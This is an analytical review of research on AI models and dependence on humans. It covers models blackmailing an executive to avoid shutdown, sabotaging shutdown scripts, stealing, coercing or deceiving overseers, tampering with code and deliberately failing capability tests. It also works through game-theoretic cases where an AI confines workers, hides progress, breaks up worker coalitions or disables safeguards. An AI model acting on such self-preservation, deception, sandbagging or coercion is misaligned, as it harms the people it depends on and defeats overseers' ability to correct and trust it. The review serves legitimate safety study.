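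Some models almost never used the grid, while others used it often, up to 36 times in a single run. Scarcity substantially increased theft in nearly half the models. But some stole even when they began with enough power to survive, so need can't fully explain the theft. The models almost never gave each other power. Those that obeyed the rule survived only about half the time, although even in the scarcest version the battery held enough for all four if they shared it equally.

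The people in this game are victims of theft rather than suppliers. The grid keeps delivering power however badly the models treat its users, so they have no practical reason to protect those users. The explicit warning also means the game partly tests obedience. Mohammadi and Yavari reduced the theft by up to 54 per cent by adding simulated guilt and satisfaction, which the program described to the models in words.

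Models also behave differently from one another when nobody tells them what is right. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed them in a world with two rich patches of food, where they could share with each other or attack. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had plenty, while those running on GPT-4o continued. We should therefore be careful about generalizing from one model to AI as a whole.

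*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with three factories and 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each day, every resident chooses a factory to work at, and each factory's output is divided equally among its workers. A resident needs about one unit of output a day to stay alive. Residents can also send messages, give resources away, attack others or merge factories.

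The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one human value at a time. When they removed benevolence, the population quickly collapsed, and the damage rose sharply once about a quarter of the residents lacked it. Emphasising power kept the population low and coincided with more betrayal and deception. In one case, a resident demanded resources from another and attacked when the other refused. In another, a resident without benevolence sent friendly messages to a weaker neighbour before attacking it.

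These residents have little reason to keep their colleagues alive. A factory with n workers produces this fraction of its capacity:

1/(1 + e<sup>−0.3(n − 6)</sup>)

Each new worker raises a factory's total output but lowers each worker's share. A resident working alone gets about 18 per cent of the factory's capacity, while each of six workers gets only 8 per cent. If all 25 residents spread out evenly, the factories produce about 17 units a day, well short of the 25 or so that the residents need. Zhang and colleagues designed the community to test models under scarcity. The test shows that prompted values change how models treat rivals, but it doesn't show how an agent treats people whose work it needs.

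The prompts also limit what we can conclude. If a researcher tells a model to value power and it then betrays its neighbours, it may be playing the role the prompt suggests. The researchers acknowledge that prompts produce temporary tendencies and don't reveal a model's lasting values.

### Threats and blackmail

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave one agent ways to influence another and told it to use them. In most of their scenarios, an agent asked an overseer to approve a request that the overseer had good reason to reject. Depending on the run, the researchers told the agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer. For coercion, they gave it tools that could penalize the overseer or put a named person at risk.

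Telling the agent to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. The overseers never gave a threat as their reason for approving. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the time they said it had no bearing on their decision. The 6-point increase may overstate the effect of threats, because the agent could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision.

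An overseer can reject a request and lose little, but in another scenario both sides needed an agreement because two agents had to find a meeting time for their users. When the first agent applied no pressure, it got its preferred time in 2.7 per cent of runs. The table shows the results when the researchers told it to use each method.

| Method | Gets its preferred time | No meeting at all |
|---|---|---|
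| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion often got the agent what it wanted, but failed negotiations cancelled most of the gain. This supports the view that force is risky for an agent that needs the other side's cooperation. However, the coercion runs allowed only 8 turns instead of 12, and some of the failed negotiations might have ended in a deal with more time, so the result is less certain. Smith and colleagues also didn't vary how badly the agent needed the meeting.

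Models differed greatly in how often they made threats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95 per cent of the coercion runs with overseers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly all of theirs. The researchers supplied the tools and asked for coercion, so these rates show which models will follow such an instruction, but not how often a model would use coercion without one.

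The best-known case of models choosing control is a set of scenarios that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, reviewed in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026). Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies ordinary work in a simulated office. In one scenario, the model read in the company's email that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

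Like the directors in the town, the executive supplies nothing useful to the model but can switch it off. The scenario is weak evidence about how often a model would choose blackmail, because Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. The company had not seen such behaviour in real use. But Chin reports that Claude blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, so tests may understate the risk.

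Training can change the response even when the incentive stays the same. Chin describes a May 2026 follow-up in which Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. Claude's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and more recent Claude models score at or near zero. The executive had no more leverage than before, so the improvement must have come from the model. Anthropic's tests still found other problems, including models that secretly tampered with code.

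Shutdown experiments by Palisade Research also show that a model's resistance to shutdown depends heavily on its instructions and on which model it is. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when no instruction told it to comply, but in only 7 when the instructions said to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the shutdown go ahead. Here too, the model needed nothing for its task from the people who could shut it down.

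### A test that would vary dependence

None of these studies varies how much an agent depends on its suppliers while also letting it choose among paying, protecting, coercing, farming and replacing them. The closest studies include only some of these options.

| Experiment | Did dependence vary? | What could the agent do? |
|---|---|---|
| Campfire trading | Yes, through the night penalty | Trade, give food away, steal or obstruct |
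| Vampire-bat game | Yes, through how often the partner finds food | Share equally or take more |
| Farming | Partly, through the supply of wild food | Tend the crop or forage |
| Assistant and bystander | No | Help, obstruct or freeze |
| Factory community | No | Give, threaten or attack |
| Scheduling | No | Argue, deceive or threaten |

A better test could turn the data-centre town into a simulation. One learning agent, the keeper, would run a machine that produces 100 units a year with repairs and 100θ without them. Ten others, the workers, could repair the machine, work carelessly, damage it, grow food on their own plots or leave. Floods would strike at random.

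Each year the keeper would divide its budget between wages, a flood wall, guards who punish refusal, and robots. It could also take part of the workers' food and decide how many new workers to raise. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation whose agents can give each other energy or try to rob each other. Robbery uses up an extra unit of energy and succeeds more often against a weaker victim. Researchers could make force use up the keeper's resources in a similar way, then gradually raise the amount to find out when the keeper switches from guards to wages.

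The researchers would set θ at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and try a low and a high value for each of five other variables: the workers' income from their plots, the price of guards, the price of robots, the keeper's patience, and how much of the work it can observe. This makes 160 worlds, or 1,600 runs with ten runs in each.

Simple arithmetic gives a first prediction. Suppose the workers would accept 40 units a year between them. Forced workers would do only 70 per cent as much useful work, and guards and upkeep would cost 15. If the keeper can observe the work and does not buy robots, it can expect these yearly gains:

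| The keeper's choice | θ = 0 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the workers | **60** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Force them | 55 | **64** | **73** | 82 |
| Do without them | 0 | 30 | 60 | **90** |

The keeper pays its workers when it needs them most, because careless work would spoil too much of its output. As its dependence falls, careless work does less damage, and the keeper turns to force. Once it can produce nearly everything alone, it lets the workers go. If this is right, workers are in most danger of force when the keeper depends on them only moderately. But if the workers would accept 20 units instead of 40, force would not be the best choice in any of these columns.

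Cheap robots would change the result again. If they cost 300 units to buy and 10 a year to run, and could do all the work, a keeper with δ = 0.95 would buy them at the three lower values of θ, including where it would otherwise pay, but a keeper with δ = 0.90 would not buy them at any of the values.

Other theories make predictions that the researchers could test by changing one condition at a time.

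| What the researchers change | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Remove the guards and raise θ | Workers end up worse off than before the keeper arrived once θ passes Mohseni's limit, or sooner if the keeper can ruin their plots |
| Let workers demand a new price after the keeper has built specialised equipment | The keeper builds less of it or chooses equipment that anyone can repair, as Klein and colleagues expect |
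| Give workers better plots | Domar's rule predicts more force, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts less if the keeper can't observe effort |
| Make the keeper likely to lose control soon | It takes everything at once instead of a yearly share, as Olson argued |
| Add a rival keeper that uses the same workers | Both spend less on things that benefit them equally, unless workers can favour the more helpful one, as Lo and Zhao found |

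Comparing better and worse plots would be most informative, because the theories predict different effects on the use of force. If better plots led the keeper to use more force when it could watch the work and less when it couldn't, Domar could be right about jobs the keeper can watch, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky about jobs it can't.

The researchers would record how much the keeper spent on each response, how many workers survived, and how much they earned compared with workers in identical worlds without a keeper. They could use Yang and colleagues' measure of empowerment to see whether healthy, well-paid workers had any control over their lives. They should also occasionally take control of a worker, as Garbus and Pollack did, and make it try to leave.

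If language models played the keeper, the researchers would also need a strict way to count threats. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, provides one for blackmail. The model must contact the victim and make clear that it will reveal personal information unless the victim complies. Thinking about blackmail doesn't count, and neither does reporting the information to somebody else.

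Learning agents can miss the best strategy, as the foragers did when wild food was plentiful. A keeper that never uses force may never have discovered it. The researchers could start keepers with different habits, such as paying or forcing their workers. If these keepers ended up treating their workers the same way, the incentives would be a more convincing explanation than the starting habits.

With language models, it is also hard to tell whether a model pays its workers because it needs them or because it was trained to be decent. The runs at θ = 1 would help to separate these explanations, because the workers contribute nothing there and any kindness must have a cause other than need for their work, such as training or fear of sabotage. The researchers could then remove the workers' ability to do damage and see how much kindness remained. They should also describe the options in neutral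 words, since a model that reads "guards" and "punish" may recognise that its ethics are being tested.

The last step would be to replace the simulated workers with volunteers who play for money, with fines and blocked exits standing in for violence. Volunteers may find ways to resist that simulated workers never learn. If keepers trained on simulated workers used force but those trained on volunteers offered pay instead, the simulations would have made force look easier than it is.

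## Arranging the dependence so that it protects people

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, raised the possibility that people might keep AI dependent on them by deliberately delaying its ability to maintain itself, because they could then bargain with machines that still needed physical help. Whether this would protect anyone depends on who does the bargaining and how else the AI could get that help.

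### Who holds the leverage

Suppose the AI in the town produces 100 units a year with a repair crew and nothing without one. Two identical crews live there, and the AI needs only one. Each crew earned 25 a year before the AI came, but a crew that doesn't work for it now gets only 10 from its gardens. If the first crew asks for 50, the second can take the job by asking for 49, and then the first can ask for 48. The bidding stops at 10, because a crew would rather garden than work for less. The AI keeps 90, although it would have nothing without repairs, and both crews are 15 units worse off than before.

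Mohseni proves that this happens whenever two or more identical groups can each supply what the AI needs. Each group says how much it wants in return, and the AI deals with the group that asks for the least. If that group asks for more than the disagreement payoff, a rejected group would gain by asking for less. The result holds however much the AI needs the input. If the groups have different disagreement payoffs, the winner gets at most the second-lowest of them. In the town, if one crew's gardens yielded 10 and the other's 18, the winning crew would get no more than 18.

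The crews can escape this by bargaining together. If talks fail, they have 20 units between them and the AI has nothing. If they agree, one crew works while the other gardens, and the total rises to 110. That is a gain of 90, and splitting it evenly with the AI leaves the crews with 65 between them, or 32.5 each.

But the AI pays 55 for work it could otherwise get for 10, so it would gain 45 a year by breaking up the coalition. It could offer one crew 40 to defect, or threaten whoever organises the meetings. The crews would be safer if their old employers would take them back at 25, because then no crew would have to accept less than 25, even without a coalition.

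The same result applies to proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Mohseni accepts that this control preserves leverage over AI, but points out that the leverage belongs to whoever controls the hardware. An AI that needs chips has a reason to pay and protect the people who can withhold them. Everyone else benefits only if those people share the gains or demand good treatment for others too.

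Average incomes could hide losses among most of the population. In Mohseni's example, an elite that makes up 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. If the AI can produce half its output alone, it must have an alignment of 0.73 to keep average income above the pre-AI baseline, and 0.81 to keep the other 95 per cent above it. At 0.75, average income would be above the baseline, but the 95 per cent would be worse off than before.

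Concentrated control also means the AI has to bribe or threaten fewer people. Governments could require several independent bodies to approve each large supply of chips, so that the AI would have to win over all of them. But if approval from any one body were enough, the AI could play them off against each other, as it did with the two crews. It could do the same with countries that compete to host data centres.

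### Monitoring dependence and keeping the power to act

Mohseni recommends tracking how much of an AI's labour, chips and power still requires people, as well as how capable the AI is. An AI can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test, but a robot factory would be much harder to hide. Inspectors in the town could also stop human repairs in one hall for a month and measure how far output fell. The AI might let output fall further than necessary, so the trial would give only a minimum estimate of what it could do without those repairs.

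Monitoring lets people see how much longer they can rely on the AI needing them, and so when they must have another form of leverage. It doesn't itself make the AI treat anyone better.

One other form is the ability to impose costs. Let γ be the share of its potential output that an AI would lose in a conflict, and x<sub>h</sub> the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before AI. Mohseni shows that an AI with no alignment can prefer a deal that leaves people above their baseline to a conflict only if

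x<sub>h</sub> < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need a 0.2 share of the AI's output and θ is 0.9. Their help is then worth only 0.1 of the output, which is too little to secure that share. If they could also destroy 0.15 of the output, their combined leverage would be 0.25, and a deal that gives them the share they need would be possible again. But the AI would do better still if it could disarm them.

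People may also become unable to use the power they have over an AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI but in practice can't, because they have no other way to run essential services. Backup systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over would make stopping the AI less harmful. In the town, cutting the AI's electricity would also cut the hospital's, at a loss of 25 units, so nobody would do it over a theft of 10. A hospital generator that reduced the loss to 5 would make the threat to cut the electricity believable.

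Lo and Zhao explain how people might gradually lose such abilities. In their model, people who stay independent of AI have a fraction c fewer children in normal times. But AI systems fail with probability p in each human generation, and when they do, only independent people have children. On these assumptions, the family lines that grow fastest keep a share p/c of their members independent, so fewer people remain who could restrict AI as it becomes more reliable. If c is 0.1, the share is a half when failures come once in 20 generations and a tenth when they come once in 100.

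Evolution of this kind would take centuries. Budget decisions can have the same effect much sooner, since a hospital that hasn't had to work without its AI system in ten years may stop paying for drills that practice doing so.

Mohseni also recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt the transition, because a stronger AI would demand better terms for itself. The technicians, for example, should reach an agreement on their pensions before they let the robots in. An early agreement would still depend on alignment, because something would have to enforce it later. Mohseni notes that the enforcer would be either another AI, whose own alignment matters, or a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

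### Letting AIs own property and make contracts

Under present law an AI can't own anything or enforce a bargain, so one that wants computing power for its own goals has no lawful way to buy it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes conflict more likely. They illustrate the danger with a game between people and an AI whose goals differ from theirs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
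|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs some of the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade for what it would otherwise have to take. For example, it could invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack.

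They think a simple right not to be switched off would work less well. It benefits AIs only at people's expense, so AIs would doubt that people would keep respecting it. It might also be too little to prevent a fight. To keep the peace, an AI that obeys people must get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both are possible if the total to divide is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999.

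The case for trade is weaker than the figure of 1,667 suggests, because that figure values future trades as much as present ones. If an AI discounts the future steeply enough, no number of trades will be enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more were needed. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A fairly patient AI would meet that threshold with one trade a day, since it equals a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, but almost no AI would be patient enough with one trade a year.

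Each side also has to trust the other. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, an AI that thinks people are more likely than not to attack still does better by attacking first. Rights help only if AIs believe people will respect those rights and people believe AIs will keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have had less religious conflict recently. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies continued to have something to offer each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if people had nothing to sell, or if they used up the resource that was scarcest for AIs. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as the AI's dependence on people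 ends.

Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" as a way to make peace last longer. This system would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. It would raise γ, but it would also give an AI a reason to disable it first, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

Property rights could also make the technicians' position worse, because the AI in the town could legally buy the other employers, the road and the water supply. That would lower the technicians' disagreement point, which is what they would have if they stopped working for the AI. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts can deter it with fines, whereas threats can't deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down. A law could forbid the AI to buy up its workers' alternatives, and the fines would matter to it as long as a court could collect them.

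Companies may not want to build AIs with these rights. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Salib discussed whether they could do so profitably. A company has little reason to spend billions training an AI that keeps everything it earns, so the law would have to set the owner's share.

### Deals with AIs that have other goals

A company could offer an AI a deal without changing the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its true goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security flaws it knew about. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools to check whether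 the AI had kept its word.

An early AI may have few better options than negotiating with people. Its developers will soon replace it, and its successor may have quite different goals. It could try to influence the successor's training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developers' failure to align it shows how hard it is to train an AI to have particular goals. It also can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet.

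Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of gaining complete control, which it values at 1,000 units, and would lose nothing by failing. Trying is then worth 10 units to it. If people offer it 40 units not to try, and it thinks there is an even chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 20, so it accepts. A later AI with a 30 per cent chance of success and the same doubt about the promise would need an offer of more than 600. People could offer less if better security lowered the AI's chance of success, or if they had a reputation for keeping their promises.

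Under these deals, an AI depends on people for money rather than labour. An AI that is waiting for its money loses it if a later AI seizes control, so it has a reason to help people stay in charge. It has no reason to confine the technicians, though it might try to influence the trustees. Its reason to help people ends once the fund has paid out.

Redwood Research sees credibility as the main obstacle to making deals with AIs. An AI normally forgets a negotiation, while the people involved remember what it revealed. Developers also have an obvious reason to fake an offer, to find out whether an AI is misaligned. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal to attach a trusted "honest" label to real offers and to compensate AIs that people have deceived in safety tests. It also isn't clear whether a deal made with an AI in one conversation would bind the same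 model in others.

Payment could also encourage scheming. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI can earn more by scheming and keeping the evidence. AIs may not respond to money anyway. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving them, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude accepted over 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The experiment supports giving AIs a way to object, but provides little evidence that payment would persuade a seriously scheming AI to cooperate.

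### How deliberate dependence can backfire

Keeping an AI dependent makes its suppliers more valuable to it, and therefore makes control over them more valuable. Suppose robots could raise the town AI's independence from θ = 0.3 to θ = 0.8, but people forbid them. Full output is 100, the AI has a discount factor of 0.95, and controlling the technicians costs 10 a year. Counting only what the AI loses to walkouts or spends on control, its incentives are:

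| Chance of a walkout each year | Yearly value of control with robots (θ = 0.8) | Yearly value of control without robots (θ = 0.3) | Most the AI would spend to get the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 30% | 6 | **21** | 76 |

If the technicians are restless, a ban meant to give people leverage would instead lead the AI to confine them and secretly develop robots to replace them. With robots, the AI would leave the technicians free, because control would use 10 units a year and prevent only 6 in losses from walkouts. Without robots, it gains by confining them. Robots would still save it 4 units a year, so it would spend up to 76 units on developing them in secret, and would have every reason to look helpless in the meantime.

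Yamakawa recognised that holding back an AI that is meant to maintain itself may entrench the conflict people hoped to avoid. Yamakawa suggests that conflict might not arise if AIs succeeded in promoting the technologies they need to survive, and that people might even help them. But helping an AI that doesn't care about people would remove people's leverage over it along with its reason to control them, so this makes sense only if people have good reason to trust the AI.

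An AI that depended on only a few people could end up farming them. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a superintelligent AI that keeps people as repairers in case a solar flare disables its machines. It would keep as few as possible, decide which of them had children, and raise each generation to be content and to fear life without it. It would avoid altering their minds too much, since they would need to improvise in an emergency. The scenario is speculative, and the writer doubts that a superintelligence would need people at all. But it shows that an AI could depend on a human crew and keep them healthy and happy while denying them freedom and leaving most of humanity unprotected.

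### Making control less attractive

Deliberate dependence is much less dangerous when supply is reliable, as the first row of the table shows. But technicians who promised never to stop work would have no leverage. They need to work reliably as long as the AI treats them well and stop when it doesn't.

They could publish terms, such as fair pay, freedom to leave and a ban on buying up other employers. Suppose the chance of a stoppage is 2 per cent if the AI keeps the terms and 50 per cent if it breaks them. At θ = 0.3, the AI would lose an average of 33.6 more units a year by breaking the terms than by keeping them. If it had no other way to prevent strikes, it would keep the terms as long as following them lost it less than that.

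The AI could also use guards to force the technicians to work. If the guards take 10 units and end all strikes, the AI will keep the terms only if it loses less than 8.6 units by doing so. If forced technicians also work carelessly and lose the AI another 20 units, that limit rises to 28.6. The amount the AI would lose by forcing people to work therefore limits what they can demand by threatening to stop.

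Good outside options make coercion less worthwhile for the AI in most relevant cases. A technician with savings and a welcoming city nearby is harder to keep by force, and when the AI can't observe her effort, a better alternative leads it to use less force. If it can watch everything she does, higher wages elsewhere may instead give it more reason to use force. Her alternatives therefore need protection from the AI, through laws it can't change or employers it can't buy. It also helps if her work requires judgement and the people who do it live in many places.

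The price of human crews' work should be fixed before the AI builds anything that only those crews can run. Otherwise the AI will fear that they'll demand more once it has invested, and it will choose equipment that doesn't need them. A coalition of crews could set one price for all its members and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes. This would stop the AI from playing crews off against each other and stop the crews from raising the price later. If crews also withheld help only from AIs that broke the terms, AIs that kept the terms would have an advantage over their rivals. Lo and Zhao's model has a similar rule, in which people repair only the AIs that helped them.

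To reduce the motive to hide progress, people would have to let an AI gain something by revealing it. Mohseni therefore advises against halting AIs just because they are capable. In the earlier example, continuing was worth 100 to a capable AI and a test caught concealment 40 per cent of the time, so the AI could expect 60 from hiding and nothing from honesty. If people let an honest AI continue under limits that left it 50, it would gain only 10 by hiding. Honesty would then be its better choice if the test caught concealment more than half the time.
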